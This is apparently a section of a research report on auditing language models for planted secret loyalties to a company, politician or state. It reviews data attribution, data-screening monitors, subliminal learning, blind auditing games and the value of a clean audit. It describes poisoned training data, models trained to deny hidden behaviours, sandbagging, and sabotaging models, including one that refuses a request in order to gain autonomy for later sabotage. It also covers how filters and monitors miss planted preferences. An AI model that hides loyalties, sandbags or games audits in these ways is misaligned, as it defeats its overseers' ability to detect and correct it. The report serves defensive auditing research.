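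Resemblance can also mislead an auditor who wants to know where a model learned a particular fact. *DataDignity* (2026) tested this with disguised and indirect questions, and its best method ranked the right document in the top ten about 52% of the time, compared with 37% for an ordinary search. It therefore helps to use methods that depend on different information, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) divides into gradients, the model's internal states, and shared wording alone. An example that ranks highly on all three is a better lead than one that ranks highly only on wording.

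### A search through 60,000 examples

Suppose somebody has planted 2,000 examples favouring Arden in a fine-tuning dataset of 60,000. The auditor has already noticed that the model prefers Arden to Corwin when their offers are identical, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Fix a measurable behaviour. Here it is the model's score for "Arden" minus its score for "Corwin", averaged over 200 prompts with identical offers.
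2. Score all 60,000 examples by their influence on this difference.
3. Read the top 100, along with 100 random examples and the top 100 for a preference between two other suppliers.
4. Remove the suspicious examples, retrain a small model and see whether the favouritism disappears.

If the precision among the top 100 is 80%, the auditor will read 80 planted examples and 20 innocent ones, such as news stories about Arden. A random 100 would contain about three planted examples, so the auditor should easily notice the difference. But those 80 are only 4% of the planted examples. Removing just them would leave 1,920, which is probably enough to teach the preference.

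The auditor therefore looks for something the top examples share. Suppose 78 of them come from one file of 2,500 examples, which contains 1,950 of the planted ones. Retraining might give these results:

| Removed before retraining | Planted examples left | Small model chooses Arden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2,000 | 78% |
| The top 100 | 1,920 | 77% |
| 2,500 random examples | about 1,917 | 78% |
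| The suspicious file | 50 | 52% |

The last two rows remove the same amount of data, so the fall to 52% must come from what the file contained. The auditor should repeat each run with different random starting values, because small differences can arise by chance. If the small model shows no favouritism even when trained on everything, the auditor can't conclude anything about the large one from this test.

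Attribution can list the 100 top-ranked training examples for any behaviour, even if nobody planted any. Parikh found almost no brand recommendations in the training data that gave one model its brand preferences. In such a case, the top 100 examples would probably have little in common, and removing them would probably have little effect.

### Screening the data without a suspect

Attribution starts from favouritism that somebody has already observed. An auditor who has observed none can instead have a language model read the training data. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the three datasets in which they had diluted their loyal examples with ordinary conversations. They drew 100 random transcripts from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each transcript from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The instructions didn't mention loyalty or politicians.

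| Planted share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Planted ones among them | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor raised two false alarms in every sample, so precision fell only because there were fewer planted transcripts to find. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 planted transcripts, of which the monitor caught between a third and a half. With counts this small, one transcript more or less would change the percentages considerably.

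At similar rates, a monitor that read all 60,000 examples in a dataset with 2,000 planted ones would flag about 800 planted examples and 1,160 innocent ones. The auditor would hardly need to tell them apart, because one politician's name would keep recurring in the flagged transcripts. This is an advantage over questioning the trained models, which never revealed the loyalty unless the questioner already knew who the politician was.

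But these examples encouraged political violence, which a monitor can easily flag as concerning. A contract review that describes Arden's cap on penalties as standard would probably get a 1. To find subtler favouritism, the auditor could have the monitor rate how favourable each answer is to every company it mentions, then compare each company's average with those of similar companies.

### Preferences in innocent-looking text

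A model can sometimes learn favouritism from training examples that individually favour nobody. In subliminal learning, a model trained on text written by another model picks up that model's preferences, even if the text consists only of numbers. A reader would not see a preference for dogs in a list of numbers, but attribution might still detect it, because attribution measures an example's effect on the model rather than its meaning.

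*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this with number sequences that transmitted a preference for an animal to three small models. In a Qwen model, the 30% of examples that influence functions scored highest transmitted a preference for dogs as strongly as the full dataset did. Influence functions worked less well for elephants in the same model, and ranking whole examples was nearly useless for most animals in an OLMo model. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, probably because only a few tokens in each sequence carry the preference.

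Their method also required the name of the animal, so an auditor would need to suspect Arden before using it. They tried a version that subtracted the average score for 16 other animals, much as an auditor would use matched controls, but it was among the least effective.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with preferences closer to a loyalty, favouring Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The training data consisted of short, ordinary answers with no obvious reference to the favoured entity. The two main kinds of filter, one based on word frequencies and the other on a language model's judgement, caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of the planted examples and flagged clean data about as often. Even a judge that was told which entity the data favoured and how the data had been made did no better. The same kinds of filter caught every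 example of a conventional backdoor, so they weren't simply badly designed.

Rewording the training data didn't remove the preference either. After another model had paraphrased every answer in it, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 60% of its responses to questions about its favourites, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

They then asked the models trained to favour Reagan questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 concluded that something was wrong in every audit of the four models, but also in 30% of audits of a clean model. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of GPT-4.1 and 30% of audits of Gemma 3, but never for GPT-4.1 Mini or OLMo 2. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, GPT-5 flagged a problem in 0–80% of audits, depending on the model, and never named the trigger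 or the favoured entity.

An auditor in this position would know a model had a problem but often not whom it favoured. Draganov and colleagues suggest looking inside the model, for example by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. But their main datasets consisted entirely of planted examples, a much higher share than a developer would normally have. They also didn't formally test whether human readers could notice something the filters had missed.

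### Recovering the instruction behind a dataset

A method called SALVE may be able to name a preference from innocent-looking data without a candidate. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a model often acquires a preference from an instruction in its prompt. If a model wrote a list of numbers after being told to love cats, the same instruction should make that list slightly more probable. SALVE therefore searches for the instruction $s$ that best explains the whole dataset:

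$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p(y \mid x, s) \right]$,

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the response in the data. The number of possible instructions is enormous, so SALVE first adjusts a set of numerical inputs that stand in for an instruction. It then asks the model to put them into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that make the data most probable.

On four datasets of 10,000 number sequences, 18 of the 20 instructions that SALVE recovered named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to put the instruction into words got 17 right, and methods that search for the text directly got none right. SALVE could also identify preferences in datasets that had not passed them on to a model during training, so an auditor might catch a planted preference before it did harm.

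This is the most encouraging result for an open search on innocent-looking data, but Hu and colleagues tested the method on animals, flattery and general misbehaviour, not on companies or politicians. Their number sequences also all came from a model with one instruction, whereas a developer's dataset combines text from many sources. An instruction that explains 2,000 examples might do little to explain the other 58,000, so it would make sense to run the search on each source separately.

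### Logs and commit history

None of these methods helps an auditor who can't see the training data. Outsiders usually can't, since many developers that publish a model's weights keep its training data private. Even the developer's own staff may find the wrong source. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to a successor through the synthetic training data it writes. The auditor would then trace the examples to the older model and have to investigate how that model was trained. They also consider it an open problem whether defenders can reliably find the responsible examples, even when they know the behaviour. They note that filters that work in experiments often discard too much harmless data at scale.

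Company records can help when the training examples don't. Version-control systems record each change to a program with its author, time and description. Similar records may exist for datasets and for access to the training system. Once attribution identifies a file, the auditor can ask who added it, who approved it and which program generated it.

Suppose an engineer with no role in procurement added the suspicious file and described the change as "formatting fixes". If the program that generated the file contains an instruction to favour Arden, the auditor has the principal's name and good evidence of intent, even if every example looks innocent. If a colleague had instead approved the file for a customer-service product that Arden commissioned, the file would have a more ordinary explanation, but the developer would still have to explain why the preference had spread to Belmont's purchasing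 advice.

The auditor can narrow the search by comparing saved versions of the model to find when the favouritism appeared. If it appeared between 3 and 10 March, the auditor can start with the data and code that entered training that week. A file may have been in the repository long before a training run first used it, so the auditor should also check the settings that determined which files each run used.

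An employee with enough access could hide their involvement by deleting a log or using a colleague's account, so the company should keep copies of its records that its training staff can't edit. If somebody planted the text on a public website, the developer's records might show when it downloaded the page, but they wouldn't show who wrote the text. The auditor would have to find that out from the website.

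## How well whole audits have done and what a clean result is worth

Researchers who know what they hid in a model can usually find some tool that detects it, so a fairer test is to give the model to investigators who don't know what was hidden. Several groups have run such tests with human teams or AI agents, and the results give a rough idea of how often an audit finds a hidden behaviour. An auditor needs that figure most after finding nothing, because it determines how reassuring a clean result should be.

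### The hidden-objectives game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-known of these tests, from 2025. The test used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that conceals 52 false beliefs about errors in reward models, which imitate human judges and grade a model's answers during training. The red team that made this version trained it to exploit 47 of the supposed errors, and it also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the belief that reward models give them high scores, so the red team concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

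Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Their access varied, and one team couldn't see any of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to identify the errors of reward models as the cause and produce the full list.

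The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active. One feature was most active on training documents about errors in reward models. Any team that found these documents could read the list in them or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

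Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, was equally good at finding the documents. The search could work without the model's activations because both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems with unintended behaviours. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs can extract information hidden in the model.

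SAEs had an advantage when the investigator started from an odd recipe instead. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But SAE features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and turning them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic then studied eight techniques with the answer known. Some had the model write in voices other than the assistant's. The model's text revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour. An empty prompt produced such information 2.4% of the time. One of the researchers called the 2.4% an artefact of the training method and expected about 0% if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training text.

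The documents are the main reason to be cautious about applying these results to a secret loyalty. Someone who trains a model to favour Arden need not include texts that explain the favouritism, so there may be no small file that reveals it. The hidden objective was also easier to recognise than a principal would be. A feature for scoring errors stands out in an omelette recipe, but an auditor would expect to see a feature for Arden in a contract with Arden.

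### A replication, and agents in place of teams

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning. After that training, having the model write the user's messages or continue a third-person account revealed almost nothing.

A public SAE, trained on the original Llama model, was more informative. The researchers added up each feature's activity at the assistant token over many conversations and examined the top 20. One feature was active when the model acted on its beliefs, for example by writing needless decimals or urging the user to vote, and also on the documents about reward models. But in the original Llama model this feature responds mostly to technical text such as chemistry, so an auditor who relied on a label from that model might well have skipped it.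 The researchers ran no auditing game and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same game twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaces the teams with AI agents that can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the original game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

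Four independent agents would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%) if someone could always recognise the right answer among the four. So either the agents tended to miss the same things or pooling lost some correct answers. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, as they had been for the human teams.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't establish whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on the benchmark's 56 Llama models trained to deny their hidden behaviour. The 14 behaviours range from constant flattery to a preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour has four models because the researchers taught it in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then added either a weaker or a stronger kind of denial training.

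The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

These figures come from corrected models. In the first version, about 11% of the examples used for the stronger denial training wrongly taught the model to write a user's message. As a result, some models followed their answers with invented user replies. The researchers found the error by scanning the agent's transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

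| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

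The three best results came from techniques that had made no difference on their own. They became useful once a second model was asked for ideas, wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, and returned all the replies.

How the models were trained mattered about as much as which tools the agent had. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models taught through documents with the weaker denial training, and 22.2% on models taught through conversations with the stronger kind. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

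White-box tools helped only with the easiest group:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Denial training | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

These results give little support for looking inside models, but they aren't a fair test of everything an auditor could do there. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always returned results for the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't supply others. Cywiński and colleagues found that a model's secret is often missing from its activations when the model doesn't need to use it. None of the 13 sets of tools compared the model with a trusted version, although that method has produced some of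 the best results on narrow fine-tunes.

### Behaviours that depend on who is involved

Two of the 14 behaviours depend on a particular entity. One, called "secret loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In an earlier account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all. An agent that never asks about foreign policy would not see it. They also tuned their tools on six behaviours, including this one, so success on these models would slightly overstate how well the tools would do on an unfamiliar loyalty.

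The agent had no list of possible principals and no matched controls. It could have given the model the same dispute with different countries in the two roles, but only if it thought of this itself. The benchmark therefore tests open search and shows little about how well an auditor would do by working through a list of states.

The other behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and no white-box tool helped. When a second model supplied varied prompts and the suspect model wrote the users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model taught through documents and 14 of 16 on the one taught through conversations. Both models had the weaker denial training. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different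 companies and found the favouritism.

This result is encouraging because the agent came up with a name without starting from a suspect. A model secretly loyal to Arden might write user messages that ask about Arden's contracts. But the technique worked because the training had made the model likely to produce messages from a certain kind of user. If the loyal examples were a small part of a large and varied dataset, the model would be less likely to write such messages, and an auditor might have to read thousands of them to notice that one supplier appeared too often.

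The white-box tools probably failed because the favouritism depends on who the user is, and nothing in a generic prompt suggests that the user is from Anthropic.

### From a clue to the right hypothesis

White-box tools produced clues that the agent failed to use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

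Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Judging whether a clue fits a known behaviour is fairly easy, but working out the behaviour from the clue is much harder. Agents also neglected useful tools, never trying plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Bad clues wasted their time as well. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the model about a third as often as they did without them, and half of the agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

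Sometimes a clue did lead the agent to the right question. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. One version of it learned this from documents and then received the weaker of the denial trainings. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded on this version in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles, but two of the black-box techniques raised this to 15.

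This gap should matter less in a search for a loyalty if the clue is a name. An auditor who sees features for "tenders" and "bearings" still has to think of supplier bias, but one who sees "Arden" can immediately run the comparison with Corwin. A program could run such comparisons for every name a tool produces, so the agent would not have to guess which names matter, and its early hypotheses would have less influence on what it tests.

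### Innocent models among the suspects

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would flag a model that has nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include such models in its test of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. It gave some of the five harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team of auditors.

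In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three innocent models, although Taylor and colleagues think the game's scoring rules led the team to exaggerate. One of the innocent models was a copy of the small model the team was using as its trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing. The team was willing to deploy only one model, Cedar, which was a sandbagger.

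The probes were right about Cedar. Its scores were raised on many different tests, more consistently than any other model's. But double negatives also raised an innocent model's scores, and the team couldn't distinguish that effect from deception. The team had little confidence in the probes and based its verdicts mostly on prompting. A white-box tool can therefore give the correct answer without improving the audit if the auditor has no good way to check it.

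The second phase allowed another 80 person-hours and some training. The team trained some of the models on a single correct answer to a test question, expecting a sandbagger to improve much more than an honest model. This exposed Cedar and cleared one innocent model. But the team also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger and finished with two of five correct, fewer than coin tosses would average. The team had run out of time to train that model on the one test where it sandbagged, which Taylor and colleagues later found would have raised its score by about 35 points.

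The games involved only one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so they don't provide detection rates. In the practice game, the red team barely tried to mislead the blue team, which accused none of the innocent models. The error rate therefore depended heavily on how hard the red team tried to cause errors. The main game's rules also made the audit easier for the blue team by barring the red team from training models against white-box detectors.

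### Saboteurs in a company's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but to generally behave normally for others. This is close to a secret loyalty in reverse, because the behaviour depends on whose interests are at stake. They mixed the saboteurs with two innocent models and gave all five to a researcher who normally helps run these audits.

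An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations, using about 700 different starting instructions. The researcher had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that the sabotaging models were sabotaging and less than 50% confidence that the others were.

Without the researcher, the automated audit would have identified only one saboteur. The other two had average misconduct scores similar to those of the innocent models, and the overall report didn't mention their sabotage. Summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged it, but these were lost among the summaries of thousands of other conversations, many with unrelated minor faults. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

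Three things made this audit easier than a search for an unknown principal. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Most importantly, the audit already included a score for sabotaging Anthropic, so the target was among its candidates. Without a score for favouring Arden, an audit could average away evidence of loyalty to Arden in the same way. Grouping scores by the entity that benefits, and reading the worst cases for each, would reduce that risk.

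### Loyalty in system cards, and tests that look like tests

Published safety reports offer some evidence about loyalty, mostly indirect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model's worst behaviour came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, rather than from an unrelated hidden goal. That judgement is about misconduct Anthropic had observed, and a loyalty that none of the tests activated would not have produced any.

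*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, also describes a test of favouritism in which Claude models rated transcripts that they were told Claude had written. Mythos Preview favoured these by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism. The test has the same design as changing Arden's name to Corwin, and an auditor could extend it to hundreds of companies, politicians and states.

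Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is better at following the company's published principles, resisting misuse and avoiding risky behaviour that nobody asked for, and that it flatters users and makes things up less. A model could improve on all of these measures and still have a hidden loyalty that leads it to rank one supplier too high.

All these tests depend on the model behaving in an audit as it would elsewhere. In one conversation from the saboteur audit, a model under pressure to make an unauthorised release considered whether the request was a trap. An auditor who saw only the reply would have recorded its refusal as good behaviour, but the model had reasoned that refusing might "build trust and give me more autonomy later for actual sabotage".

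Anthropic has measured how realistic its automated audits look by asking a language model judge to tell an audit transcript from a real one. On scenarios that tempt a coding agent to cheat, the judge mistook the audit for the real transcript in 4.6% of cases (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. In scenarios with very high stakes, the task itself became the main sign that a transcript came from an audit.

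That is relatively good news for finding a loyalty to Arden, because reviewing a contract is ordinary work. Belmont could even replay contracts that the model reviewed last year, changing only the supplier's name. A loyalty that appears only when its principal could seize power would be much harder to test for convincingly. White-box tools don't fully avoid this problem, because a probe may have little to detect if the model never considers helping its principal when it believes it is being tested.

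### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before the audit there is a 1% chance that Belmont's model has a secret loyalty. Write this prior probability as $p$, the audit's sensitivity as $s$ and its false-alarm rate as $f$. After a clean result, the chance that the model is loyal to somebody is

$P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{clean}) = \dfrac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$.

With no false alarms and a sensitivity of 22%, this gives 0.0078/0.9978, or about 0.8%. The audit has barely changed the estimate. With a sensitivity of 87% it gives about 0.13%. The table uses success rates from blind audits as if they were sensitivities for a secret loyalty, again with no false alarms:

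| Source of the figure | Sensitivity | Chance of loyalty after a clean result, from 1% | From 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box audits of a narrow loyalty, principal unknown | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, all tools | 22% | 0.78% | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, all models, chat alone | 35.5% | 0.65% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench, all models, best tool | 58% | 0.42% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, easiest models, best tool | 87% | 0.13% | 1.4% |

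The first row comes from Lamerton and Roger, whose auditors found the loyalty only after they knew the politician's name. If Belmont's model had a loyalty that narrow and the auditor used only their techniques, a clean result would be worthless.

The other rows assume no false alarms, which favors their results. The agent in AuditBench always makes ten guesses, so it never reports that a model is clean. An auditor would have to test each guess and reject the false ones, and rejecting a correct guess by mistake would lower the sensitivity. False alarms also make a clean result less informative, because fewer innocent models receive one. If the auditor flags innocent models as often as loyal ones, so that $f = s$, the formula returns $p$. The first phase of the sandbagging game was worse than that, since the only model the blue team cleared was guilty.

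Repeating an audit helps less when some loyalties are much harder to find than others. If every loyalty were equally easy to find, two independent audits with a sensitivity of 22% would detect 39% of loyalties, and 16 would detect 98%. But 22% is an average over behaviours, some of which are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of all possible loyalties are broad and half are narrow, and the audit detects 87% of the broad ones and none of the narrow ones. One clean result then lowers the chance of a loyalty from 1% to 0.57%, and a second lowers it only to 0.51%. Nearly all of the remaining risk is then from narrow loyalties, so the auditor would do better to change the method than to repeat it.

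The rates themselves may not apply to a real model. Some reasons suggest that they are too high:

- Narrow training leaves traces that broader training might not.
- Several AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, whereas a loyalty might appear in one out of a thousand.
- The investigators knew that at least some of the models had something to hide. An auditor who expects to find nothing may give up sooner or dismiss a faint clue.

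On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the best investigator available in late 2026, and a developer can give its auditors training data and older versions of the model and let them use more than 25,000 tokens. The figures show how widely sensitivity can vary, but an auditor shouldn't simply assume that one of them applies to Belmont's model.

### Planting loyalties to measure sensitivity

A developer can measure sensitivity more directly by planting known loyalties in copies of the model that it wants to audit, much as Treutlein and colleagues planted saboteurs. The procedure has four steps:

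1. One team gives some of the copies a known loyalty. The principals should include famous and obscure ones, and the loyalties should vary in breadth and in how the copies learned them.
2. The team trains an equal number of copies on something harmless, so that signs of extra training don't give the loyal ones away.
3. Somebody else removes the labels and mixes the copies with the original.
4. The auditor examines every model in the same way and gives a verdict on each, including the principal's name.

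The share of planted loyalties that the auditor finds is an estimate of the sensitivity, and the share of harmless copies that the auditor flags is an estimate of the false-alarm rate. With few copies, both estimates are rough. If the auditor finds all $n$ planted loyalties, the true sensitivity could still be as low as $0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence:

| Planted loyalties, all found | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of loyalty after a clean result, from 1% |
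| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 37% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.14% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.05% |

The first row applies to the saboteur audit, which found three out of three. That is a good result, but an audit with a sensitivity of only 37% would get the same result one time in 20.

The original model may already have a real loyalty, which every copy would probably share. If the auditor keeps flagging supposedly harmless copies and naming the same company, the developer should investigate that company before counting these as false alarms.

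The measured sensitivity also applies only to loyalties like the planted ones. Fine-tuning a finished model is the easiest way to make the copies, but it tends to produce loyalties that are unusually easy to detect. Planting some loyalties earlier in training, perhaps in a smaller model of the same family, would give a more realistic figure. To measure how well the audit detects loyalties that stay hidden when a model suspects a test, the developer would have to plant some that behave this way.

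The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' study judged five models in two hours. At that pace, one person could judge 59 loyal copies and 59 harmless ones in about 47 hours, so the auditor's time needn't be the main obstacle. The developer would also have to train the copies and run the automated conversations.
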